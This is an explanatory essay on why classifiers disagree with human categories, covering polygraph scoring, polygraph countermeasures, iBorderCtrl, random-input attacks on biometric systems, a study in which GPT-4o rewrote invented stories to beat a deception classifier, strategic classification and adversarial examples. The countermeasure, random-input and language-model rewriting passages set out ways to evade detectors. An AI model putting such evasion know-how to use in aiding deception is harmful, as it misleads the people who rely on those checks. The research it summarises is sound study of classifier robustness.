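# Why a classifier's decision boundary differs from the human category, and how attackers use the difference

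## What a lie detector measures and what people mean by a lie

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to a category. It might label an email as spam, a scan as showing a tumour, or a face as that of the passport's holder. Engineers usually fit the rule to examples that people have labelled, rather than writing it by hand. The rule can agree with people on almost every ordinary case and still depend on something other than what people mean by the category. The rule and people will then disagree on some inputs, and anyone who wants to get past the classifier can look for them. Computer scientists call an input built for this purpose an adversarial example. The lie detector is an older and simpler case of the same mismatch, because it takes only a few measurements and most people have a fairly firm idea of what a lie is.

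Under the standard philosophical definition, which *Lying and Deception* sets out, you lie if you say something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. A polygraph, the usual lie detector, records breathing, the activity of the heart and blood vessels, and how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. A "deceptive" result means that a score calculated from these recordings passed a cut-off, so it is defined without reference to what the person believes or intends.

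Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, which faults the dictionary's version for requiring that the statement be false. A man who tells the police that his friend has gone abroad, believing the friend is upstairs, has lied even if the friend really has gone abroad. Ordinary usage is looser still. *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?* reports a study of 300 people, which found that people think it possible to lie indirectly, such as through misleading hints and gestures. Careful people therefore disagree about the edges of the human category, meaning the label that people would give on careful judgement, but none of these disputes is about heart rate.

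Informed supporters of the polygraph accept that it does not detect lies directly. In *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from the British security research centre CREST, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin said that the test does not measure a "lie response" in any way. Grubin, who helped bring polygraph testing into the supervision of British sex offenders, thinks it picks up bodily reactions to material that is salient and personally experienced. His opponent, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, had objected at the start of the debate that the common form of the test has no solid theory behind it, and Grubin answered that salience and mental effort supply one. Even if Grubin is right about the mechanism, salience is not the same as lying, because a question about a murdered wife is also salient to an innocent husband.

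### Calm liars and nervous truth-tellers

The common form of the lie detector test is the comparison question test. As Vrij described it in the CREST debate, the examiner mixes relevant questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as whether the examinee has ever hurt anyone. The examiner steers everyone, guilty or not, into answering no to the comparison questions. An innocent person should then react more strongly to those questions, where he is lying, and a guilty person more strongly to the relevant ones, where the danger is greater. The result depends on the difference between the two reactions, so someone who sweats evenly throughout the test does not fail for that reason alone.

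An examinee is "nervous" here if he reacts more to the relevant questions than to the comparison questions, and "calm" if he does not. Either may be lying or telling the truth, so there are four kinds of examinee.

| Examinee | Machine's label | People's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous liar | deceptive | lie | agreement |
| Calm liar | truthful | lie | a missed lie |
| Calm truth-teller | truthful | no lie | agreement |
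| Nervous truth-teller | deceptive | no lie | a false accusation |

The polygraph misclassifies calm liars and nervous truth-tellers, and neither is unusual. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that the states people associate with deception, such as fear of being judged deceptive, do affect what the polygraph records, but also arise in people who are telling the truth. Some evidence suggested that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may react the way a liar is supposed to. This is a problem because police give the test mainly to suspects. Vrij also noted that an examiner who already believes someone is guilty tends to stress the relevant questions, which makes a failed test more likely. Some liars have little fear of the test, and others alter their reactions on purpose, using techniques that polygraph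 researchers call countermeasures.

Some notation makes the mismatch exact. Let *x* be one examination: a person, a question, an answer and everything that the sensors recorded. Write *f(x)* for the machine's label and *h(x)* for the label people would give if they knew what the examinee believed and intended, with 1 for a lie and 0 for no lie. A feature is any measurable property of the input that the machine's score depends on, such as the size of the rise in skin conductance. The score *s(x)* is the number that the machine computes from the features, and the threshold *t* is the cut-off above which it gives the positive label:

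*f(x)* = 1 if *s(x)* > *t*, and *f(x)* = 0 otherwise.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, here those with *s(x)* = *t*. The disagreement region is the set of inputs for which *f(x)* ≠ *h(x)*, and here it consists of calm liars and nervous truth-tellers.

Suppose an honest suspect and a lying one produce identical recordings. Every feature has the same value for both, so the score and *f* are also the same, but *h* differs. Any rule that uses only those features must be wrong about one of the suspects, so collecting more examples can't shrink this part of the disagreement region. The rest of the region comes from the rule itself, which may use the features poorly.

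### How scoring software learns its rule

Polygraph examiners traditionally read the charts by eye. The National Research Council reviewed two programs that analyze them by calculation: PolyScore, from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and the Computerized Polygraph System (CPS), which grew out of research at the University of Utah. Both begin with the raw signals from the chest, the abdomen, the circulation and the skin. PolyScore first removes slow drift from the skin and circulation signals by subtracting from each point the average of the 30 seconds on either side. Both programs then reduce each signal to a few numbers, a step called feature extraction. The later version of CPS uses only three features: the height of the skin conductance response, the rise in the baseline of the cardiograph, and the length of the line that the breathing trace draws. Finally,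 both programs put the reactions to relevant and comparison questions on a common scale within each person, so that someone who sweats heavily at everything does not stand out.

What remains is to turn the features into a label. PolyScore has mostly used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

*s(x)* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₖxₖ*

It converts the sum into an estimated probability of deception,

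*p(x)* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s(x)*)).

Fitting picks the weights that make the known labels of the training cases as probable as possible. In one early version, the range of the skin response had a weight of about +5.5, a measure of changing blood volume about +3.1 and a breathing measure about −2.6, with two smaller weights for the pulse. PolyScore gave the label "deceptive" when the probability *p* was above 0.95, "truthful" when it was below 0.05, and "inconclusive" in between. *p* exceeds 0.95 exactly when the score *s* exceeds the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. Because *s* is a weighted sum of the features, the boundary for a "deceptive" label is a flat surface in the space of features. An increase of 0.1 in the skin feature adds 0.55 to the score and multiplies the estimated odds of deception by about 1.7, regardless of why the person sweated.

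CPS uses discriminant analysis, which also produces a weighted sum. It fits one normal curve to the scores of truthful people and another to the scores of deceptive people, then compares the heights of the two curves at the examinee's score. Kircher, Kristjansson and colleagues report in *Human and Computer Decision-Making in the Psychophysiological Detection of Deception* that the two methods produce virtually identical diagnoses from the same measurements.

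The labels matter more than the method. PolyScore 3.0 was fitted to 323 criminal examinations of presumed liars and 301 of presumed truth-tellers. According to the National Research Council, the presumptions rested on confessions and guilty pleas in some cases and on agreement among polygraph examiners in others. The committee rejected examiners' agreement as a criterion of truth because examiners read the same charts. PolyScore was therefore fitted to a proxy for *h(x)*, one that counts an innocent man who confesses as a liar.

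A rule can also overfit, which means it matches accidents of its training cases and then does badly on new ones. The committee tried this on several hundred polygraphs from real criminal cases and found it easy to build rules that appeared to separate liars from truth-tellers perfectly, provided the rules used many features. Such rules are usually no longer perfect when tested on cases that were not used to fit them. Part of the reason is that once there are as many features as cases, a flat boundary can in general reproduce any labelling, even a random one.

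PolyScore 5.1 uses 22 features, which its developers chose from about 10,000 candidates, partly by statistical significance, using a database of 1,488 cases. Even if all 10,000 candidates were unrelated to deception, about 500 would pass the customary 5 percent test by chance. The developers held back a random quarter of the cases as a check, but the committee thought this only partly addressed the problem. They declined to tell the committee which features they had kept.

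Kircher and colleagues took 25 signs that a US Defense Department school taught its examiners to look for in polygraph charts, and found that 12 were diagnostic in a first sample of criminal cases. Only three proved valid and reliable across three independent samples. They fitted a rule to 80 cases, using skin response, cardiograph baseline and breathing, and tested it on 80 new ones. Excluding the 26.5 percent of outcomes that were inconclusive, the rule was right about 81.5 percent of the truthful suspects and 87.9 percent of the deceptive ones. Counting the inconclusive outcomes, it gave a correct verdict somewhat more than 60 percent of the time.

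The polygraph's features carry information about lying, but different scoring rules that use them can make the same mistakes. In late 1997, three researchers sent the developers of five scoring programs the same 97 charts from criminal cases, 56 from deceptive people and 41 from truthful ones. According to the National Research Council, all five programs correctly labelled 36 of the deceptive people and 16 of the truthful ones, and all five wrongly labelled the same three truthful people as deceptive. The sample favoured the programs, because the original examiners had judged most of the cases correctly. Most of the programs were also developed from very similar databases, which may partly explain the shared errors.

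### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

At a given threshold, a classifier's true positive rate is the share of liars who fail the test, and its false positive rate is the share of truthful people who fail it. The accuracy index *A* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

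The National Research Council calculated how a polygraph with *A* = 0.90 would perform at two thresholds in a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Correct labels, of 10,000 | 8,400 | 9,953 |

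The low threshold catches most of the spies, but only one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. The high threshold passes nearly all the loyal employees, but it also passes eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of the people correctly, yet a machine that passed everyone would be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

Both columns follow from a simple model, which the National Research Council adopted for convenience. In this model, truthful people's scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and liars' scores follow a curve of the same width with mean *d*. The difference between a random liar's score and a random truth-teller's score has mean *d* and variance 2. It is therefore positive with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. That probability is the accuracy index. Setting it to 0.90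 gives *d*/√2 ≈ 1.28, so *d* ≈ 1.81.

To catch 80 percent of the spies, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below the liars' mean, at *t* ≈ 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97. About 16.6 percent of the truthful curve lies above that point, or about 1,657 of the 9,990 loyal employees. To catch 20 percent of the spies, the threshold moves to *t* ≈ 1.81 + 0.84 = 2.65, and about 0.4 percent of the truthful curve lies above it, or 40 employees. The published table has 1,598 and 39, and a note elsewhere in the same book has 1,664 for the first figure. These differences are probably due to rounding and are too small to matter here.

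Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 2.65 thus spares about 1,600 honest people a false accusation but misses six more spies. It changes how strong a reaction counts as too strong, but the machine measures a reaction at either setting, and the two curves stay where they are. Catching eight spies with only 40 false accusations would require curves about 3.5 standard deviations apart, which means an accuracy index of about 0.993. Only better features, or better use of the present ones, could separate the curves that far.

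With the threshold halfway between the two curves, a test that scores 0.90 misclassifies about 18 percent of each group, so the score does not mean that the test is right 90 percent of the time. Assuming 0.90 was also generous. The National Research Council found 57 usable studies, all of them about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and judged that the accuracy in these studies was almost certainly higher than in the field. Laboratory volunteers vary less than real suspects and risk far less. Field studies tend to include cases in which the examination led to the confession that was later used as proof. The committee nevertheless concluded that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for people without training in countermeasures. It found almost no direct evidence on employee screening and expected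 accuracy there to be lower.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt among criminal suspects than in the workforce with ten spies. The National Research Council calculated that among 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail would be guilty, depending on the threshold. In the workforce, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who fail would be innocent. The results differ because the proportion of guilty people differs, while the rule and the disagreement region stay the same.

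Scoring software can mislead badly if it ignores what share of examinees are lying. Both PolyScore and CPS appear to assume that half are. If so, a reported 0.95 probability of lying means that a liar is 19 times as likely as a truth-teller to produce those recordings. If only one examinee in 1,000 is a liar, the odds that this examinee is lying are 19 to 999, a probability of a little under 2 percent.

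### A border interview by webcam

The European Union put about €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a project that used cameras and a neural network to try to detect when travellers were lying. An animated border guard questioned them through their own webcams before they set out, and software from Manchester Metropolitan University searched their faces for what the project called "biomarkers of deceit".

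In *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Lina Dencik of Cardiff University reconstructed the software's design from public documents. The software reduced each second of video to 38 features, including blinks of the left eye, reddening of the face, head movements and the person's gender. The training data came from 32 volunteers, 17 in a deceptive role and 15 in a truthful one. The deceivers received a false identity with a short life story, and packed a suitcase with soap powder that stood in for drugs. "Deceptive" in this dataset therefore means something like "playing a smuggler in a laboratory, on instruction", which is far from *h(x)*, and arguably further than a confession is.

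The developers tested the network nine times, each time on one truthful and one deceptive person whom they had left out of the training data. Average accuracy was about 76 percent for the truthful volunteers and 74 percent for the deceptive ones, but accuracy on the deceptive volunteer was 100 percent in five rounds and 10 percent in another. When the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95 percent. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think overfitting very likely, and one would expect the gap between 75 and 95 percent if the network had partly learned to recognise individuals. The 86,586 stretches of video came from only 32 people, fewer than the number of features.

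If the developers' average figures are accurate and 5 percent of travellers lie, then among 1,000 travellers the system flags about 37 of the 50 liars, along with about 232 honest people. Roughly one in seven flagged travellers has lied.

In 2019 a reporter took a lie detector test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered all 16 questions truthfully, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*. The system judged four of her answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman told her that it recommended further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned the details only by filing a request under European privacy law. Four wrong verdicts on 16 honest answers is close to what we would expect from the developers' own trial, though one traveller's results can't establish an error rate.

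EU law still does not ban such systems outright. The AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies polygraphs and similar tools for migration, asylum and border control as high-risk. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes that the Act chose this classification over a prohibition in the migration field. One example in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* is a system, similar to iBorderCtrl, that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses during an interview and gives the officer a credibility indicator. Software that only transcribes the interview falls outside the high-risk class because it infers nothing about deception. The high-risk label does not make a border polygraph lawful, since the Act's recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the label only "insofar as their use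 is permitted" under other Union and national law.

The duties that come with the label will apply to border polygraphs from 2 December 2027, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Public authorities that already have such a system in service by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design.

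## How people defeat lie detectors and biometric gates

A classifier's accuracy is the probability that *f(x)* = *h(x)* for an input *x* drawn at random from *D*, the distribution that inputs come from, so an error on a very rare input barely affects it. An attacker chooses his input, and he needs only one that the classifier gets wrong in his favour. There may still be many such inputs when the classifier is right 99.9 percent of the time.

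An attacker cannot use every input in the disagreement region. A liar would probably pass a polygraph test if he felt no fear of it, but few people can switch off fear at will, whereas almost anyone can press a toe against the floor. The attack surface is the part of the region that an attacker can reach without unacceptable expense, effort, pain or risk of getting caught. If *c(x, x′)* measures the burden of changing input *x* to *x′*, and *B* is the most he will accept, his attack surface consists of the inputs *x′* for which *f(x′)* ≠ *h(x′)* and *c(x, x′)* ≤ *B*. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different attack surfaces, so accuracy is a poor guide to security.

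### Reacting to the wrong questions

The comparison question test, called the control-question test in older writing, uses a score that in simplified form is *s* = *r* − *k*, where *r* is the examinee's reaction to the relevant questions, which are about the crime, and *k* is his reaction to the comparison questions. Suppose a guilty man has *r* = 6 and *k* = 4, so his score is 2 and the examiner judges him deceptive. If he bites his tongue during the comparison questions and raises *k* to 8, he is still lying and *r* is still 6, but his score falls to −2, which is the pattern examiners expect from an innocent person.

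*Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) explains that a countermeasure has to reverse the expected difference between the reactions to comparison questions (*k*) and relevant questions (*r*). Someone who damps or exaggerates all his reactions can at most make the result inconclusive. The National Research Council lists several ways to raise *k*, including stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe, tensing muscles and imagining something exciting. The examinee also has to recognise the comparison questions, and published guides explain how. Lowering *r* would work equally well in theory. Polygraph researchers widely believe that people can't do it, but the Council found no study that had tested this.

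In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994), Honts, Raskin and Kircher had 100 of 120 participants commit a mock crime and trained 80 of those 100 in countermeasures. About half of the trained participants passed the polygraph test, and their countermeasures were hard to detect.

Coaching seems to matter more than information. Honts and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which guilty people received detailed information about the test and possible countermeasures, but no training, and did no better. Their own study looked at what people try without help. They paid 192 volunteers to take a polygraph test and offered each a dollar more for passing. Half of the volunteers had first stolen an envelope containing a dollar. Afterwards, 90 percent of the guilty and 46 percent of the innocent said they had tried at least one countermeasure. Most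 had used mental tricks, such as telling themselves the theft was only part of a study. These tricks did not measurably change the scores of the guilty.

Innocent people who tried countermeasures averaged −3.9 on a scale where positive numbers indicate truthfulness, while innocent people who didn't try any averaged +4.6. The countermeasures may have lowered their scores, as Honts and colleagues conclude. But the volunteers chose whether to use countermeasures, and those who felt themselves reacting strongly to the accusation may have been the most likely to try them.

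Three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school then read the charts and rated how likely each volunteer was to have used countermeasures. Their ratings were unrelated to what the volunteers reported, with an average correlation of −0.01, and the instructors agreed only weakly with one another. Nearly half of their firm judgements that someone had used countermeasures were about innocent people. This matters in practice because examiners often treat the use of countermeasures much like a confession. In a 1999 Ohio case that Honts and colleagues quote, a police sergeant testified that people use countermeasures for only one reason, "to cover deception".

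The National Research Council points out that spies are so rare that almost everyone who uses countermeasures in employee screening is not a spy. Some loyal employees use them because they don't want to risk their careers on an imperfect test. Several agencies nevertheless told the Council that they may treat a person caught using countermeasures like one who failed the test.

The laboratory evidence on trained countermeasures has serious gaps, so the real risk could be higher or lower than the studies suggest. All the studies the Council reviewed used mock crimes, and most of the findings of large effects came from Honts and his collaborators. The training was short and little was at stake, so a spy with months of preparation might do better than the volunteers, but he might do worse against an experienced interrogator. The Council found no research on training examiners to detect countermeasures,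 and apparently nobody had studied whether each countermeasure produces a distinctive pattern of bodily responses. One study suggested that motion sensors can detect some muscle tensing, but no study showed that examiners can detect mental countermeasures. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the polygraph research published after the Council's book and concluded that its quality had changed little.

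The National Research Council argued that to be confident a test will withstand tricks nobody has studied, one needs a well-supported theory of what the test measures and how those measurements respond to deliberate interference. The polygraph has no such theory, and more studies of known countermeasures would not settle whether it can withstand new ones that attackers invent.

### What one standard deviation does to the spy hunt

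In the workforce of 10,000 people with ten spies, the test catches 80 percent of spies at the low threshold, *t* ≈ 0.97. Suppose, for illustration, that a countermeasure lowers a liar's score by one standard deviation. The mean of the liars' curve falls from 1.81 to 0.81, which is 0.16 standard deviations below the threshold, so only about 44 percent of the curve lies above the threshold. The test now catches four or five of the ten spies instead of eight. The loyal employees' scores do not change, so about 1,600 of them still fail. At the high threshold, detection falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

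The examiner could restore the old detection rate by lowering the threshold one standard deviation as well, to about −0.03. But slightly more than half of truthful scores are above that threshold, so about 5,100 loyal employees would fail. If every liar uses the countermeasure, the accuracy index drops from 0.90 to Φ(0.81/√2), or about 0.72. A validation study would still report 0.90 if its volunteers used no countermeasures.

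### Random numbers accepted as a face

A trained liar imitates an innocent person's polygraph chart. Some attacks work without imitating anyone, because a classifier also labels inputs unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary training does not force the classifier's acceptance region (the set of inputs it labels positive) to stay close to the real examples.

In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) studied classifiers that decide whether a face, a voice or a way of walking belongs to a particular user. Their simplest example has a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1. All the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on real people, but it accepts half of all random numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows nothing about the user and submits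 random numbers gets in after two attempts on average.

Adding features does not necessarily solve the problem, even though real samples then fill a vanishing share of the space. If a user's samples span 65 percent of the range of every feature, they fit in a box that takes up 65 percent of the space with one feature, 42 percent with two, and about 10⁻⁹⁶ of it with 512, the number of features in the face system that Zhao and colleagues built. They estimated the actual share for their face data at about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ on average. A random input therefore almost never resembles the user or anyone else, and training does not penalise a classifier for how it labels empty space. On one feature of the face data, 24 of 100 equal intervals contained no samples from the user or from the others. The boundary can run anywhere through such gaps, so much of the empty space may end up on the user's side.

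Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 16 systems from published designs, combining four kinds of data (gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices) with four kinds of classifier. Two of the classifiers were support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and one was a neural network. The team gave each system a million random lists of feature values. Nine of the 16 systems accepted the random lists more often than they accepted real samples from other people. The table shows acceptance rates for some of the systems before and after the team's proposed remedy.

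| System | Other people, before | Random lists, before | Other people, after | Random lists, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Face, linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Voice, linear support vector machine | 3% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| Voice, radial support vector machine | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Swipes, linear support vector machine | 32.5% | 49% | 34% | 1% |
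| Swipes, neural network | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |

A random list opened the worst system, the random forest for faces, on 78 percent of attempts. The random forest for voices accepted only 1 percent of random lists on average, but nearly all of them for one user. In simulations, the acceptance region for a user whose samples varied a lot could cover almost the entire space without changing the system's average error rates. A stricter threshold often did little. When Zhao and colleagues changed the threshold for swipes, the support vector machines and the neural network still accepted random lists at almost the same rate.

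To submit a list of feature values, an attacker has to bypass the camera or touchscreen, for instance through a badly configured online service or a compromised phone component. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried 100,000 images of randomly coloured pixels, which the face system had to convert into features. The random forest accepted only 2 percent of these, so its 78 percent acceptance rate depends on bypassing the camera. The linear support vector machine accepted 12 percent, more than twice its rate for real impostors. In an earlier experiment, another group drew the random values from a normal distribution and got in as only one of 16 victims. None of these experiments tested a commercial product, and many products also check that a live person is in front of the camera.

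The remedy is to add training examples in the empty space. For each user, Zhao and colleagues generated as many random feature lists as the user had real samples, with values mostly away from the user's averages, and trained the classifier to reject them. This tightened the boundary around the real samples. Fourteen of the 16 systems then accepted random lists less often than real impostors, usually without increasing ordinary errors. The exceptions were the linear support vector machines for faces and voices, probably because a single flat boundary can't wrap around a cluster of samples.

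The added examples barely helped against the random images, because the face system converts such images into features that occupy a tiny part of the feature space, where the generated lists almost never fall. After Zhao and colleagues also added features from random images to the training data, no system accepted more than 3 percent of random raw inputs. Each batch of examples protected only the region it covered, so a designer who uses this method has to guess which regions attackers will try. A classifier that accepts only inputs similar to the user's average sample avoids this guesswork. In simulations it accepted almost no random inputs, but it made more errors on real people.

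### Rewriting a lie for its reader

Some lie detectors analyze what people write, and a liar can use a language model to defeat them. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this on 505 short autobiographical stories. In the 243 truthful stories, people described something that had happened to them in the previous six months. For the 262 deceptive ones, people read a brief summary of such an event and made up the rest. "Deceptive" here means invented on request, which again is quite different from lying.

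In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrote the deceptive stories to seem truthful to people, and 981 participants judged ten stories each. Some rated how truthful each story was. Others rated only how detailed it was, because earlier research had found that readers who attend to detail spot lies better. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried two classifiers. One was a small language model fitted to 4,542 other stories, and the other counted words and short phrases.

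On the original stories, people who judged truthfulness directly did no better than chance, while those who judged detail rated the true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher, a small but real difference. The rewriting removed that difference. When the model had no instructions about how to sound truthful, the direct judges even rated the rewritten lies as more truthful than the true stories. The rewriting affected the classifiers less. The word counter stayed at 64 to 65 percent accuracy, and the small language model fell from 78 percent to 71 percent under one kind of rewriting and to 77 percent under the other.

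This could mean that machines are harder to fool, or only that the rewriting had aimed at people. To distinguish between these explanations, the second experiment had a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrite every deceptive story twice. For one version, the researchers told it that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other, they told it that the judge was a word-counting classifier. The prompt for this second version also included the ten word stems and phrases that mattered most to the classifier (mostly about time, such as "ago", "year" and "recent") and the probability the classifier had assigned to the original story being true. Another 302 people then judged the detail in the stories, and the same classifier classified them.

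| Version of the deceptive stories | Human readers: true stories rated higher by | Word counter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the first experiment | 0.30 standard deviations | 64% |
| Rewritten for human readers | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten for the word counter | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite reduced the accuracy of its target, either human readers or the word counter, to chance and left the other's accuracy about the same. People and the word counter must therefore have used different cues, though both did better than chance on the original stories. After the rewrite aimed at the word counter, it labeled 55 percent of the deceptive stories and 54 percent of the true ones as deceptive, so its label carried almost no information. Human readers still rated the same rewritten stories as less detailed than the true ones.

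Neither judge was very accurate to begin with, and neither was warned that stories might be rewritten. A warned judge could have used length as an easy clue, because the stories rewritten for the word counter averaged about 215 words and the true ones more than 300. However, the attacker made only one attempt per story and got no feedback, so the attack was far weaker than a search that repeatedly queries the classifier or uses its gradients. Kleinberg and colleagues used a standard numerical measure of similarity to check that the rewritten stories stayed close in meaning to the originals, but they did not ask the original writers whether the story was still theirs.

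### What a feature costs to fake

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Parents who learned of this could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with this example and models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f*. Contestant, who knows *f*, may change his input from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*. The labels are +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to him. He therefore changes his input only if he can reach some accepted input at a cost of less than 2. Jury scores a point when the label after the change, *f(x′)*, equals the true label of the original input, *h(x)*.

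With one feature, Jury's best reply is easy to work out. Suppose that applicants with at least 50 points are truly qualified and that faking each extra point lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2. Everyone is then willing to fake just under 10 points. If Jury sets the threshold at 50, it lets in everyone who started above 40. If it sets the threshold at 60, only people who started above 50 will fake enough points to reach it, and the classifier is accurate again. But an applicant who started with 52 points was already qualified and now has to add eight more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this extra effort the "cost of strategy".

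The higher threshold works only if everyone can shift their score with roughly the same effort and is willing to do so. On a polygraph test, a trained liar can shift his score easily, while most honest people do not know how or do not try. An examiner who moved the threshold to allow for countermeasures would mainly fail people who had used none, like the 5,100 loyal employees above.

With many features, the classifier should rely more on those that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 user reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can freely change the number of words in a message, so they assigned a small penalty for changing it. Removing the web address or phone number defeats the purpose of the spam, so they made that penalty ten times as large. Their classifier did better than a standard support vector machine even when spammers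 changed their messages only a little, and even when the assumed penalties were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated, and Hardt and colleagues call their penalty figures "rather arbitrary". They also proved that for some kinds of penalty, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

An organisation might prefer to hide the features its classifier uses, as PolyScore's developers did. Hardt and colleagues object that details leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule by watching whom it accepts. Even so, the rewriting experiments suggest that secrecy gives some protection, since the word counter performed almost as well on text rewritten by a model that had no information about it. Untrained volunteers also knew too little to beat the polygraph, though 90 percent of the guilty ones tried. The strategic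 model assumes that Contestant knows the classifier and picks his best response, so it describes a trained spy better than an ordinary suspect.

It also doesn't distinguish fake changes from real ones. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure the cost as a Mahalanobis distance, the size of a change relative to how much the features normally vary and move together. By that measure, a pupil who studies and a pupil who cheats have made the same change if their test scores rise equally. But the pupil who studied now knows more, and a school would want to admit her.

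Miller, Milli and Hardt drew this distinction in causal terms in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). A person who changes a feature has improved if the change also alters the fact the classifier is meant to predict, and has gamed the classifier if it doesn't. A feature is therefore open to gaming when people can easily change it without changing the fact it stands for, as with unread books or a bitten tongue. They proved that designing a classifier that rewards improvement requires working out which features cause the outcome. Data on how features and labels occur together are not, in general, enough to determine this. PolyScore's developers chose their features from data of that kind, and a feature can pass every statistical test on ordinary examinees and still change when someone presses a toe against the floor.

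## How attackers search for inputs that a model and a person read differently

An attacker can use a computer to search for changes that make a classifier mislabel an image, because an image is a list of numbers that he can change at will. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input to a trained model, whereas in a poisoning attack he tampers with the training. An evasion attack is targeted if he wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

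### A size limit in place of human judgement

Take an image *x* that the model and people label alike, so that *f(x)* = *h(x)*. The attacker wants a change *δ* that alters the model's label and leaves people's label as it was:

*f(x + δ)* ≠ *h(x)* and *h(x + δ)* = *h(x)*.

A computer can check the first condition almost instantly. Checking the second means showing each altered image to people, and a search may go through thousands of images. Researchers therefore replace the second condition with a limit on the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is called the perturbation budget. They assume that people would still give the image the same label after any change within this limit.

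Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise *L(x + δ, y)* over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is large when that probability is small.

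The size of a change can be measured in several ways. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the most common measure for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The size of *δ* is the largest change to any of these numbers (the L∞ norm), and the budget is 8/255, so every colour value may move by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Other attacks limit the straight-line distance between the two images (L2) or the number of values that change (L0).

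A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack could make the model mislabel more images. One network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labelled 94.78 percent of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

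The size limit only roughly matches what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by any of these measures. The limit can also be too high. If every value may move by more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues note, and then people can't label it either.

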